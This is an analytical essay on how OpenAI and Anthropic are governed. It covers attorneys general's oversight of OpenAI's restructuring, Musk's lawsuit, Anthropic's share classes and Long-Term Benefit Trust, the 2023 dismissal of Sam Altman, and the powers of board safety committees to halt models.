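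A charity has no stockholders, so the state's attorney general, its elected chief legal officer, is responsible for enforcing the charity's purpose. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state, even if the charity is incorporated elsewhere. The OpenAI nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California, so both attorneys general have authority over it.

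An attorney general can sue without owning shares and can ask a court to stop directors from diverting a charity's assets to private use. This power is much stronger than the one stockholders have to enforce a public benefit corporation's duties, but an attorney general has many other duties and can decide not to act.

That official may also have other aims. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), under which the state accepted OpenAI's restructuring, opens with several paragraphs about the jobs, spending and tax revenue that OpenAI brings to California. Its first commitment is that OpenAI's headquarters will stay in the state. A company that can threaten to move has bargaining power, though none of this shows that the attorney general was lenient on safety.

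### How OpenAI's structure changed

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that planned to rely on donations. By 2018 its board had concluded that donations could never pay for enough computing power, and in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, which adopted the same mission. Investors and employees could earn returns only up to a cap, and any profit beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI warned investors that its duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit.

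In December 2024 the company proposed to end this control. A new public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review that October, and she later hired her own lawyers and financial adviser. She and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to think again, and in May 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The two officials then negotiated terms, and the restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. Not For Private Gain compare the three versions, here in shortened form:

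| | Structure from 2019 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only for safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Full control of management | None beyond a minority stockholder's rights | Approval of safety and security decisions; appointment of directors |
| Attorneys general's oversight | Through the nonprofit's control of management | None over the business | Through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the new agreements |
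| Nonprofit's financial stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly worth 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises tenfold |

The attorneys general won back much of what OpenAI had proposed to give up. They had unusual leverage because OpenAI wanted assurance, before completing the deal, that they would not object. They will have such leverage again only if the company wants another major change.

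### Decisions on the mission alone

The most unusual of the new terms is a clause in the company's certificate of incorporation that requires directors to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues", not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The clause also applies to everything that members of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) do in that role. It relies on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which lets a certificate depart from the usual rules on how a board manages a company.

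Under ordinary balancing, Osprey's directors could properly decide that a large contract outweighed a modest risk to outsiders, but OpenAI's directors could not, because for them the contract would be an improper consideration. A court reviewing their decision could ask what they took into account, which is a narrower question than whether any sensible person could have approved it. A board paper that weighed lost revenue against the risk of an attack would be evidence of a breach.

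Directors could still take money into account by arguing that OpenAI must stay at the frontier to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and that it needs revenue to stay there. OpenAI used this argument to justify changing its structure in 2019 and 2025. The clause requires directors to explain how a commercial gain would serve the mission, but a sincere director may find that easy.

California's agreement doesn't define "safety and security". The term clearly covers the SSC's decisions, but the agreement describes the committee's authority partly by reference to a September 2024 resolution that OpenAI had not published when the restructuring took effect. The passage it quotes from the resolution refers to safety and security in "model development and deployment", which could reasonably include training and internal use as well as release.

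Releasing a model that can carry out cyber attacks is plainly a safety matter. Other decisions are harder to classify, such as how much computing power to reserve for safety research, or whether to sign a contract whose delivery date leaves little time for testing. Not For Private Gain criticises the clause for not explicitly covering lobbying, since a company might oppose a safety law because complying would be expensive. If a decision falls outside the clause, directors go back to balancing competing interests, with the full protection of section 365.

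The company's board and managers will usually be the first to classify a decision. They have an incentive to treat a doubtful case as an ordinary business matter, and outsiders may never learn that the question came up. A short list of decisions that always count, including starting a large training run and putting a model with dangerous capabilities to any new internal use, would have removed much of this discretion.

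### Changes that need consent or notice

A strict purpose is worth little if directors can delete it. The nonprofit holds a special class of stock, called Class N, and as long as it does so the company needs its written approval to:

- amend the article of the certificate that states the mission;
- amend the company's corporate governance guidelines;
- agree to a sale of the company or a similar event, or to a sale of its material assets taken as a whole;
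- issue more Class N shares;
- create other shares that can vote in the election of directors, with some exceptions for ordinary stock;
- change the certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of Class N shares.

The nonprofit must also give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change to its mission, an amendment that ends the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces its Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The 21 days do not start until the notice contains all the material facts. The attorney general can hire experts to examine the proposal at the nonprofit's expense.

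The notice requirement does not give the attorney general a veto. An attorney general who objects has three weeks to persuade the nonprofit or prepare a lawsuit, a short time if the transaction is complicated. The agreement also requires advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority but sets no minimum period, so the attorney general might learn that the committee is being weakened only a day before the change takes effect.

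The nonprofit's board can also give up its Class N stock, which would end the nonprofit's approval rights. Doing so might count as a change of control and require notice, and the directors would have to justify it as consistent with their duty to the mission. When the restructuring took effect, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, so nearly the same people would make any request for approval and decide on it.

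Either side can, however, take a dispute over the California agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement alone. The mission-only clause is in the company's certificate, which the company can't change without the nonprofit's approval. The Charter has weaker protection. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to help that rival. The company must publish the Charter and has agreed that it describes the principles the company will follow, but the commitment about rivals is not in the certificate. Not For Private Gain argues that it would have to be there to bind the company legally.

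### OpenAI's case and its critics' reply

In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers argued that its mission required a change of structure. They pointed out that GPT-3, a model from 2020, had taken more than 17,000 times as much computing power as the first GPT two years earlier. Rivals could pay for such growth more easily. By May 2025 xAI had raised more than $12 billion, and Google planned to spend $75 billion on AI that year. Many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because it could not offer them conventional shares, and others had invested only on condition that it changed its structure soon. If OpenAI fell behind, the lawyers argued, companies without a charitable mission would control AGI. Under the new structure, the nonprofit would exchange its existing interests for a large holding in the new company and have far more to spend on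 good causes.

Not For Private Gain accepts that the final terms are a substantial improvement on the first proposal, but still argues that the restructuring runs against the charitable purpose. OpenAI created its commercial subsidiary to pay for AGI that would benefit everyone, and Not For Private Gain argues that commercial goals have now become the purpose. The nonprofit lost its claim to profits above the caps, which OpenAI had once presented as a way to share an enormous windfall with the public. It also lost the right to govern AGI once somebody builds it. Not For Private Gain adds that the nonprofit may be tempted to favour speed when it should be cautious, because it has a right to extra shares if the share price rises tenfold within 15 years.

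The evidence about investors makes a good case for conventional shares, but a weaker one for confining the mission's priority to safety and security, because the company raised billions of dollars under the old rule. Investors may well have demanded that change too, but the lawyers' letter doesn't show that they did. The critics' case is also incomplete. OpenAI had not fully disclosed the details of the old caps and the new share rights, so critics cannot tell how much the public lost.

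### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, sued in August 2024 to enforce its founding promises. He claimed that OpenAI and its leaders had taken his money for a charity and used it to build a business. His lawyer compared the result to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*.

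Musk first had difficulty establishing his right to sue. The court dismissed the claims he brought on the nonprofit's behalf because he had no standing to bring them, according to a pretrial filing by OpenAI (2026). California's attorney general had also refused him permission to sue in the state's name, which left claims based on his own donations. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to block the restructuring and called it a "toss-up" whether those donations had created a charitable trust, meaning assets that the recipient must use for a stated charitable purpose (Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025)).

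She later sent the charitable trust claim to trial. Musk claimed that he gave on two conditions, that OpenAI be open source and that it remain a nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the gifts were unconditional. The two sides also disputed whether California law lets a donor enforce such conditions if the charity solicited the gift (MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026)).

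The verdict of 18 May 2026 left these questions unresolved. After three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The cut-off for the charitable trust claim was August 2021, three years before he filed, and the jurors found that any harm to him had occurred before then (International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026)). Their instructions were to stop there, so they never considered whether OpenAI had broken a trust. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims.

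Musk promised to appeal but had not filed a notice of appeal when Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026) reviewed the case, some time after 10 August. He would normally have to wait until the claims still pending in the case, mainly antitrust ones, were finished. He had asked the court for a separate final judgment on the charitable trust claims, but it had not entered one. Reports in the summer of 2026 that Musk's side had gone to the appeals court concern a different case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. If he does appeal, he will have to overturn a finding of fact, and the judge said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it (The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)).

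OpenAI therefore won without a ruling that its conversion was lawful, and donors to other nonprofits still do not know whether they can enforce a founding promise. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (2026), written by two legal academics, treats the case as evidence that private individuals are poor enforcers of a nonprofit's purpose. The time limit supports this view because OpenAI moved away from its original form in stages over several years. A donor who sued at the first stage would have had little harm to show, while one who waited for clear proof risked missing the deadline. California law gives the attorney general ten years to bring a case over charitable assets, but Bonta has already agreed not to object to the restructuring, provided that what OpenAI told him was true and complete.

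## Who appoints and removes the directors

Courts have so far done little to hold developers to their stated purposes, so whether a developer follows its purpose depends largely on its directors. Directors have reason to listen to whoever can replace them. In an ordinary company, where each share has one vote, anyone who buys more than half the shares can choose the whole board. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX have used special classes of stock to prevent this.

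### Votes without ownership

A share normally carries both a claim on the company's profits and a vote. US company law lets a certificate of incorporation create classes of shares that separate the two, so investors can own most of a company while somebody else controls it. One class may also have the right to fill particular board seats, whatever other stockholders want.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, holds most of a class of stock with ten votes per share. This gives him about 60% of the votes, though he owns less than a fifth of the company, and he can replace any director who tries to dismiss him. SpaceX, which has owned Elon Musk's xAI since February 2026, went public that June in an offering that concentrated power with Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Like Zuckerberg, Musk can replace directors who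 overrule him.

Founders defend such control as a way to resist investors who want quick profits, but investors sometimes want more caution than the founder does. For years Meta pushed back against stockholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it, The Straits Times reports.

At the New York Times Company, a class of stock held mostly by a family trust elects about 70% of the directors, and public investors elect the rest. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's structure with this one and with those used by Zuckerberg and Musk. Anthropic combines the two methods, with a trust that elects most of the board and founders who control most other votes.

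### Anthropic's five classes

Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, and they were due to start trading on the Nasdaq exchange the next day. When the offering closed on 20 November, investors had bought 1.127 billion Class A shares, for about $93.5 billion. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it had to file before selling shares to the public, sets out five classes:

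| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other stockholders | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the directors in a majority of seats | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters, including the election of other directors | No |
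| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, cannot take part in these votes because their Class N shares are non-voting. Amazon owns close to 11% of Anthropic and Alphabet nearly 10%. At the offer price, their Class N shares were worth about $159 billion and $149 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). If either company sells to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally become Class A and the buyer can vote.

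Class F is a single share whose weight adjusts as Anthropic issues Class A shares, so that it always carries 50.1% of the general vote. Founder LLC, a company in which each of the seven founders has one vote, holds the share. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and chairs its board, therefore need the votes of two other founders to decide how to cast it. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F vote is generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, as Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains, citing the final prospectus.

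The founders also own Class A shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's personal holding at about 1.6% of the total vote after the offering. If they all voted together, they would have about 61%. Anthropic's leaders had no extra voting power before the company prepared to list, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

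The general vote fills the three seats that the trust does not, so the founders and the trust together choose every director. The prospectus warned investors that the founders' and the trust's interests might differ from their own, and the structure could make it harder for stockholders to remove directors (UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*).

Although the trust is meant to be independent of Anthropic's managers, its power to elect directors has allowed one of them to help choose board nominees. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder can elect most of the directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

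### How the trust works

Anthropic wrote an early version of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, then called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its investment documents in 2021. It created the present trust and Class T stock in 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who helped design the trust, explains that the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two and finally three. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years.

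The trust elected its first director in May 2024, and the board later expanded to seven seats. In April 2026 the trust filled its fourth seat, which gave its directors a majority. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the trust had still not replaced him by 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026). In the trust's first three years, its directors held a majority of the filled seats for only about five weeks.

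Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The trust has been slow to replace trustees who leave. Two of the original five had left by April 2024, and it did not announce a new trustee until June 2025.

Outsiders have no say in who becomes a trustee of Anthropic's trust, although the trust is supposed to protect them. A trustee who displeases the others can lose the post within a year. In Britain, by contrast, the House of Commons votes on the public auditor, who then serves for ten years. Anthropic's trust agreement may contain further rules on selecting trustees, but Anthropic had not published it when loops wrote.

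The trust must also receive notice of certain actions that could significantly alter Anthropic or its business. loops gives two examples from the certificate in force before the listing: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. Notice gives the trustees time to object, but no right to approve or reject the action. To stop it, they must persuade the directors they elected or replace them.

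Neither example would cover the discovery that Osprey could write cyber attacks. The trustees would learn of a plan to hand the model to another company, but might not hear about a decision to let staff use it. They advise the board and management, so somebody may well tell them, but nobody has to unless the unpublished agreement requires it.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) cites the registration statement as saying that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They also cannot give orders to the directors they elect, who owe fiduciary duties to the company and its stockholders. A director who thinks the trustees are wrong should vote against their wishes, but risks losing the seat by doing so.

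If the trustees neglect their duties, Anthropic can go to court to enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, but the people Anthropic's models might harm cannot.

### Who can overrule the trust

Directors nobody can remove may also do damage. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that a separate board would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territories. In response, several American states sold nearly $1 billion of pension investments in Unilever. Law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that the board's members were hard to remove and could do as they liked, however much it hurt Unilever.

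Anthropic had a similar worry about its trust, which it called an experiment. It expected the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders to agree to most changes to it. But it also described "failsafe" provisions that would let sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majorities would rise as the trust gained board seats.

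Press accounts have put the threshold for removing the trust at 85%, but this figure is not a reliable description of the rules after the listing. Anthropic's 2023 account gives no number. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an earlier reading of the company's Delaware filings, found voting thresholds for changing the trust's powers. But in the certificate as amended in September 2026, loops found no way for stockholders to overrule the trust. Under that version, converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several other classes, so a single percentage would be a poor summary of the rule. loops inferred that any override must be in the trust agreement.

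The registration statement filed in October seems to add a way to overrule the trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger cited earlier as thezvi, concluded that the founders can do so if the employees agree. This would explain why employees received Class E stock, which has no financial value but, according to Popular AI, carries votes on specified protections. The size of the employee majority the founders would need matters, because most employees work for a founder or for someone who does.

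On this reading, the founders cannot abolish the trust's power by themselves, and outside investors cannot do it against the founders' wishes. That protects the trust from a hostile bidder or an impatient pension fund, but less so in a dispute between the trustees and management, when the trust would matter most. The employees would decide such a dispute, and they might side with the trustees if they thought a model was dangerous. But many own shares, so delaying a model to protect the public could cost them money.

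The founders' own power can end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment. The trust keeps its seats and Class A stockholders elect the other directors, according to Libnanews. This process would take about a year and a half even if all seven founders left at once.

The board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so that an unfriendly investor could not replace every elected director at one meeting. Delaware's default rule lets stockholders remove directors on a staggered board mid-term only for cause, such as serious misconduct. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that stage, though he thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The trust could choose most of the board, but it would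 have to govern through those directors.

The registration statement also provides for Class T stock passing to someone not bound by Anthropic's mission. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the public-benefit provisions. As with any public benefit corporation, those provisions would leave them wide discretion.

### Counting votes on a board of seven

The trust cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. The directors it appoints would have to do it. Before the listing, four of the seven board seats were for the trust's appointees, and one of those four was vacant. Dario and Daniela Amodei held two others, and Yasmin Razavi, elected by investors, held the last.

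Under Delaware's default rules, a board can act when a majority of its full number of directors attend, normally counting empty seats. A motion then needs the votes of a majority of those present. A company's certificate or bylaws can set stricter rules. Suppose that Anthropic's do not, that the board still has seven seats, and that every director attends except perhaps the chief executive, whose dismissal is under discussion:

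| Trust-elected directors | Is the chief executive present? | Directors present | Votes needed | Can the trust-elected directors dismiss him alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | Yes, if all agree |
| 4 | No | 6 | 4 | Yes, if all agree |
| 3 | Yes | 6 | 4 | No, they need one more vote |
| 3 | No | 5 | 3 | Yes, if all agree |

A full group of four can therefore dismiss the chief executive on its own votes, but only if all four agree. If one disagrees, the others must persuade Razavi or the chief executive's sister to vote with them. The trustees could replace the reluctant director, but this would warn the chief executive of the planned dismissal.

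The vacancy gives the three directors from outside the trust two ways to block the motion. If the chief executive attends and the three vote together, the vote ties at three to three and the motion fails. The three could also stay away, leaving only three directors present, one short of the four needed for a valid meeting. The trustees could solve both problems by filling the seat, and a trust that leaves a seat empty for months is giving up much of the power it was set up to hold.

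The certificate that "loops" describes also let the chief executive break ties, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest. He would plainly have a conflict in a vote on his own job, so he could not break that tie, but a tied motion to remove him would fail anyway. He could decide other questions, such as a three-to-three split over whether to use Osprey internally, even though he may well have made the proposal.

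It is unconfirmed whether this tie-break survived the listing. It does not appear in the summary of the new structure at the front of the registration statement or in Libnanews's account of the final prospectus. With all seven seats filled, it would matter only if a director was absent or abstained.

### OpenAI's Class N stock

OpenAI also has Class N stock, but it does almost the opposite of Anthropic's. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, holds all of it and uses it to appoint every director of the company, whom it can remove at any time. The stock also carries approval rights that let the foundation block some of the company's decisions.

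The foundation has much more formal power than Anthropic's trust, which appoints four directors and has no known veto over the company's decisions. But nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect, so if they dismissed that board for ignoring a danger, most of them would be dismissing themselves. Anthropic's trustees, however, are different people from the directors they elect and have no financial stake in those directors' decisions.

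The OpenAI Foundation's directors choose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do. This keeps investors from taking control, but outsiders cannot correct a bad choice unless an attorney general sues. An OpenAI board has used its power against a chief executive only once, and directors lost their seats afterwards.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board still had full control of the business. Its six members were Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the company's president, who chaired the board; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

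On Friday 17 November, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. Four votes were enough, and no investor could vote to reverse the decision. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had no board seat and learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

The board gave one reason in its announcement, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and offered no examples. The next day a senior executive told staff that communication between Altman and the board had broken down, and that the dismissal was not a response to malfeasance or to the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. Employees therefore had to choose whether to support a popular chief executive or four directors who would not explain their decision.

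Employees also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy shares from them in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead without Altman. Brockman resigned within hours, and several investors pressed the board to reverse its decision. By Monday the board had appointed its second interim chief executive, and Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them.

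The staff letter demanding the board's resignation came out that same Monday, and by the end of the day nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees (Fortune's figure) had threatened to leave. Sutskever signed the letter and publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor as chair and Larry Summers. Altman did not immediately regain his board seat. The new board commissioned an outside review.

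The law firm WilmerHale carried out the review, interviewing dozens of people and examining more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also criticised the directors for acting quickly, without advance notice to important stakeholders, a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. The new board expressed confidence in Altman and restored him as a director.

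The departed directors later gave the examples that their announcement had left out. In a May 2024 podcast, Toner said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She alleged that Altman had not told directors that he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In sworn testimony for Musk's lawsuit in 2025, Sutskever described writing the outside directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year.

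These accounts do not necessarily contradict the review. A chief executive who misleads directors about safety processes damages their trust, even if no particular product is unsafe. But a board can't oversee safety if it can't trust what it is told, so the published summary's distinction between trust and safety is less reassuring than OpenAI suggested. Much of the evidence, however, comes from people who wanted Altman removed, and Sutskever acknowledged relying heavily on what another executive, Mira Murati, told him.

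Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024 that they had joined the board hoping OpenAI's structure would let it govern itself. They now believed that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and wanted governments to regulate instead. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that the review had rejected the idea that safety concerns made Altman's replacement necessary, and that they had found him forthcoming. They thought the old board had handled a breakdown in personal relations badly, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its governance.

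Both sides are partly right. The directors made avoidable mistakes. They had no successor whom staff would accept, and they had not prepared even a short public account of what Altman had done. Toner has said they kept their plans secret because they expected Altman to undermine them if he found out. That is a good reason not to consult widely, but it does not explain their silence afterwards. Better preparation might have kept some employees on their side.

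The board would still have had a weak bargaining position. OpenAI's value lay largely in its staff, and Microsoft had the money, computing power and rights to OpenAI's technology that the staff would need to start again. If they had left, the directors would have controlled a charity with little beyond its mission. The directors could have accepted that outcome, and Toner reportedly argued during the crisis that letting the company fail could be consistent with its mission. But the staff would then have gone on improving the models at Microsoft, outside the nonprofit's control.

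Anthropic's trust-elected directors would face similar difficulties if they dismissed Dario Amodei. The other six founders include the heads of its computing, science and model design, and if they left, they could take many of the staff with them. If Mowshowitz has read the registration statement correctly, they might not need to threaten to leave, because founders and employees could overrule the trust by a vote.

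## Board committees with power to stop a model

When four of OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, they used the strongest power they had, and three of them lost their seats. The power to stop a single model is easier to use, because the chief executive keeps his job and employees have less reason to threaten to leave. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop a model's release, but it is unclear how much further its authority goes.

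### Five parts of a stop power

Giving a committee the power to "halt unsafe models" leaves a lot undecided. Whoever writes the rule has to settle five things in advance:

- the trigger, an event that obliges managers to bring the matter to the committee, such as a test result above a set score;
- the holder, meaning who decides and how many of them must agree;
- the scope, a list of the activities the holder can stop;
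- the default, which determines what happens if the holder does nothing;
- the lifting rule, which sets out who can end the stop and on what evidence.

Suppose Osprey's developer adopts such a rule. Once a test shows that a model can write working attacks on well-defended software, staff may not train it further or use it internally until three of the safety committee's four members vote to allow it. If the committee doesn't vote, both bans stay in place. Before voting to lift them, members must read a report on the safeguards written by someone who did not build them.

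Managers could still argue that a test result was inconclusive, but they would have few other ways to avoid this rule. Without the rule on lifting a stop, the managers who wanted the training run could declare the problem fixed themselves.

An approval right and a power to halt have different effects when a committee does not reach a decision. If a committee of four splits two against two, or cannot meet for a week, the model cannot be released under an approval right but can be under a power to halt.

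OpenAI has published no rule for its board committee as clear as the strict default its engineers work under. Since August 2026, when the company's automated monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company later added a central system called Control Room, which must give permission before a model in a research task can produce any output. Staff can use it to stop a task within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it blocks every request from frontier research until it recovers, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

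### What the SSC can do on paper

OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general makes the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) a committee of the nonprofit, so the company's board cannot abolish it. A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee the right to approve the company's actions relating to safety and security. The committee can also require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.

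Managers therefore cannot overcome the committee's objection by showing that a model passed its tests. If Osprey scored just below the Critical level, the committee could still block its release. According to Fortune (2025), the SSC's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press that the committee's remit covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues", which could include a chatbot so badly designed that it harms people's mental health.

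The chair cannot be a director of the company, but he may attend all meetings of its board and its committees. He receives everything the company regularly sends its directors, and anything else they get about AI safety and security. He can therefore hear the commercial case for a launch date before his committee considers the launch. He has no vote at those meetings, and no right to information that managers withhold from the company's board.

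The agreement specifies who holds the power to stop a model, but not how many of the committee's four members must agree to use it. It does not require managers to bring a decision to the committee at a particular time, and it has no rule for lifting a stop. When OpenAI gave the SSC its powers in September 2024, it said the committee could delay a release until safety concerns had been addressed, but did not explain who would decide whether they had been.

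It is also unclear what happens if the committee does not act. In the California Attorney General's agreement, the parties call the approval right "effective" and "consistent with current practice". Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, management made the final decision to release a model, and the board could reverse it. If that is the practice the agreement refers to, the approval right may be only a right to object, and a model would be released unless the committee acted.

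The committee's authority is clearest over releases. The phrase "model development and deployment" may also cover training and internal use, but the clause on halting mentions only release, so the company's lawyers could argue that halting a release is the most the committee can demand.

The nonprofit board's resolution of September 2024 and the contract that contains the approval right might settle these questions, but neither is public. Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI in September to release the resolution and the relevant contract language. It also noted that the company had never publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security decision. California's attorney general must promptly receive the contract and any material amendments, so the state, unlike the public, can check claims about the committee's powers.

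A contract is also easier to change than a statute. The nonprofit and the company can amend this contract between themselves, and nearly the same people sit on both boards. OpenAI is reportedly planning to list its shares in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain wants confirmation that the committee's rights would survive the listing.

### Two formal delays

The best evidence that the SSC has used its power comes from Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026. He said the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice, and that in many other cases its requests for information or more data before a final review had delayed a model. He reported no pushback from the company.

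Kolter's account, given under oath, suggests that the committee does more than receive briefings. His mention of a "final review" suggests that managers wait for the committee in practice, whatever the contract requires. If they do, the committee can hold a model back by asking a question that managers cannot yet answer, so the informal delays may matter more than the two formal ones.

Not For Private Gain points out that the public does not know when or why the committee used its powers, so it is hard to tell how severe the test was. A week's delay to a minor model would do OpenAI little harm, and managers would have no reason to resist. Holding back a flagship model while a rival launched its own would be a much better test. Kolter also spoke of delays to "models" and gave no example of the committee stopping a training run or internal use.

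### Who decided in 2026

The events of summer and autumn 2026 gave the SSC several occasions to use its authority. OpenAI stopped or delayed work more than once, but the public record of who decided is thin:

| Decision | What OpenAI did | Who the public record names |
|---|---|---|
| August pause | Announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment, and held its largest run until 28 August | The company, with its chief scientist as spokesman |
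| Release of GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Released its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, with stronger safeguards | The Safety Advisory Group, which made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership, which decided |
| September pause | Stopped training its most powerful models until 1 October | The company |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Withheld the model from the public | The company, with its head of safety systems as spokeswoman |

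*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the August pause was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, presented the pause to reporters. OpenAI's posts of 18 August and 1 September describe the pause and the restart of the largest run at length, but neither mentions the SSC. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra's release, but outsiders do not know whether the committee approved that plan.

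OpenAI has said the SSC is overseeing its investigation into the Hugging Face incident. It is unknown whether the committee took part in any decision before the attack.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an internal report on Astra's safeguards informed the recommendation of the company's Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of staff. OpenAI's leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. Two days before the launch, company officials briefed reporters on Astra's rating and safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice-president who oversees safety work, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems.

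The SSC may have reviewed Astra privately and agreed with management. But the public has no evidence that it ever voted, even though Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical and the SSC was the only body with independent power to halt it. OpenAI could publish the date and result of a vote without helping attackers.

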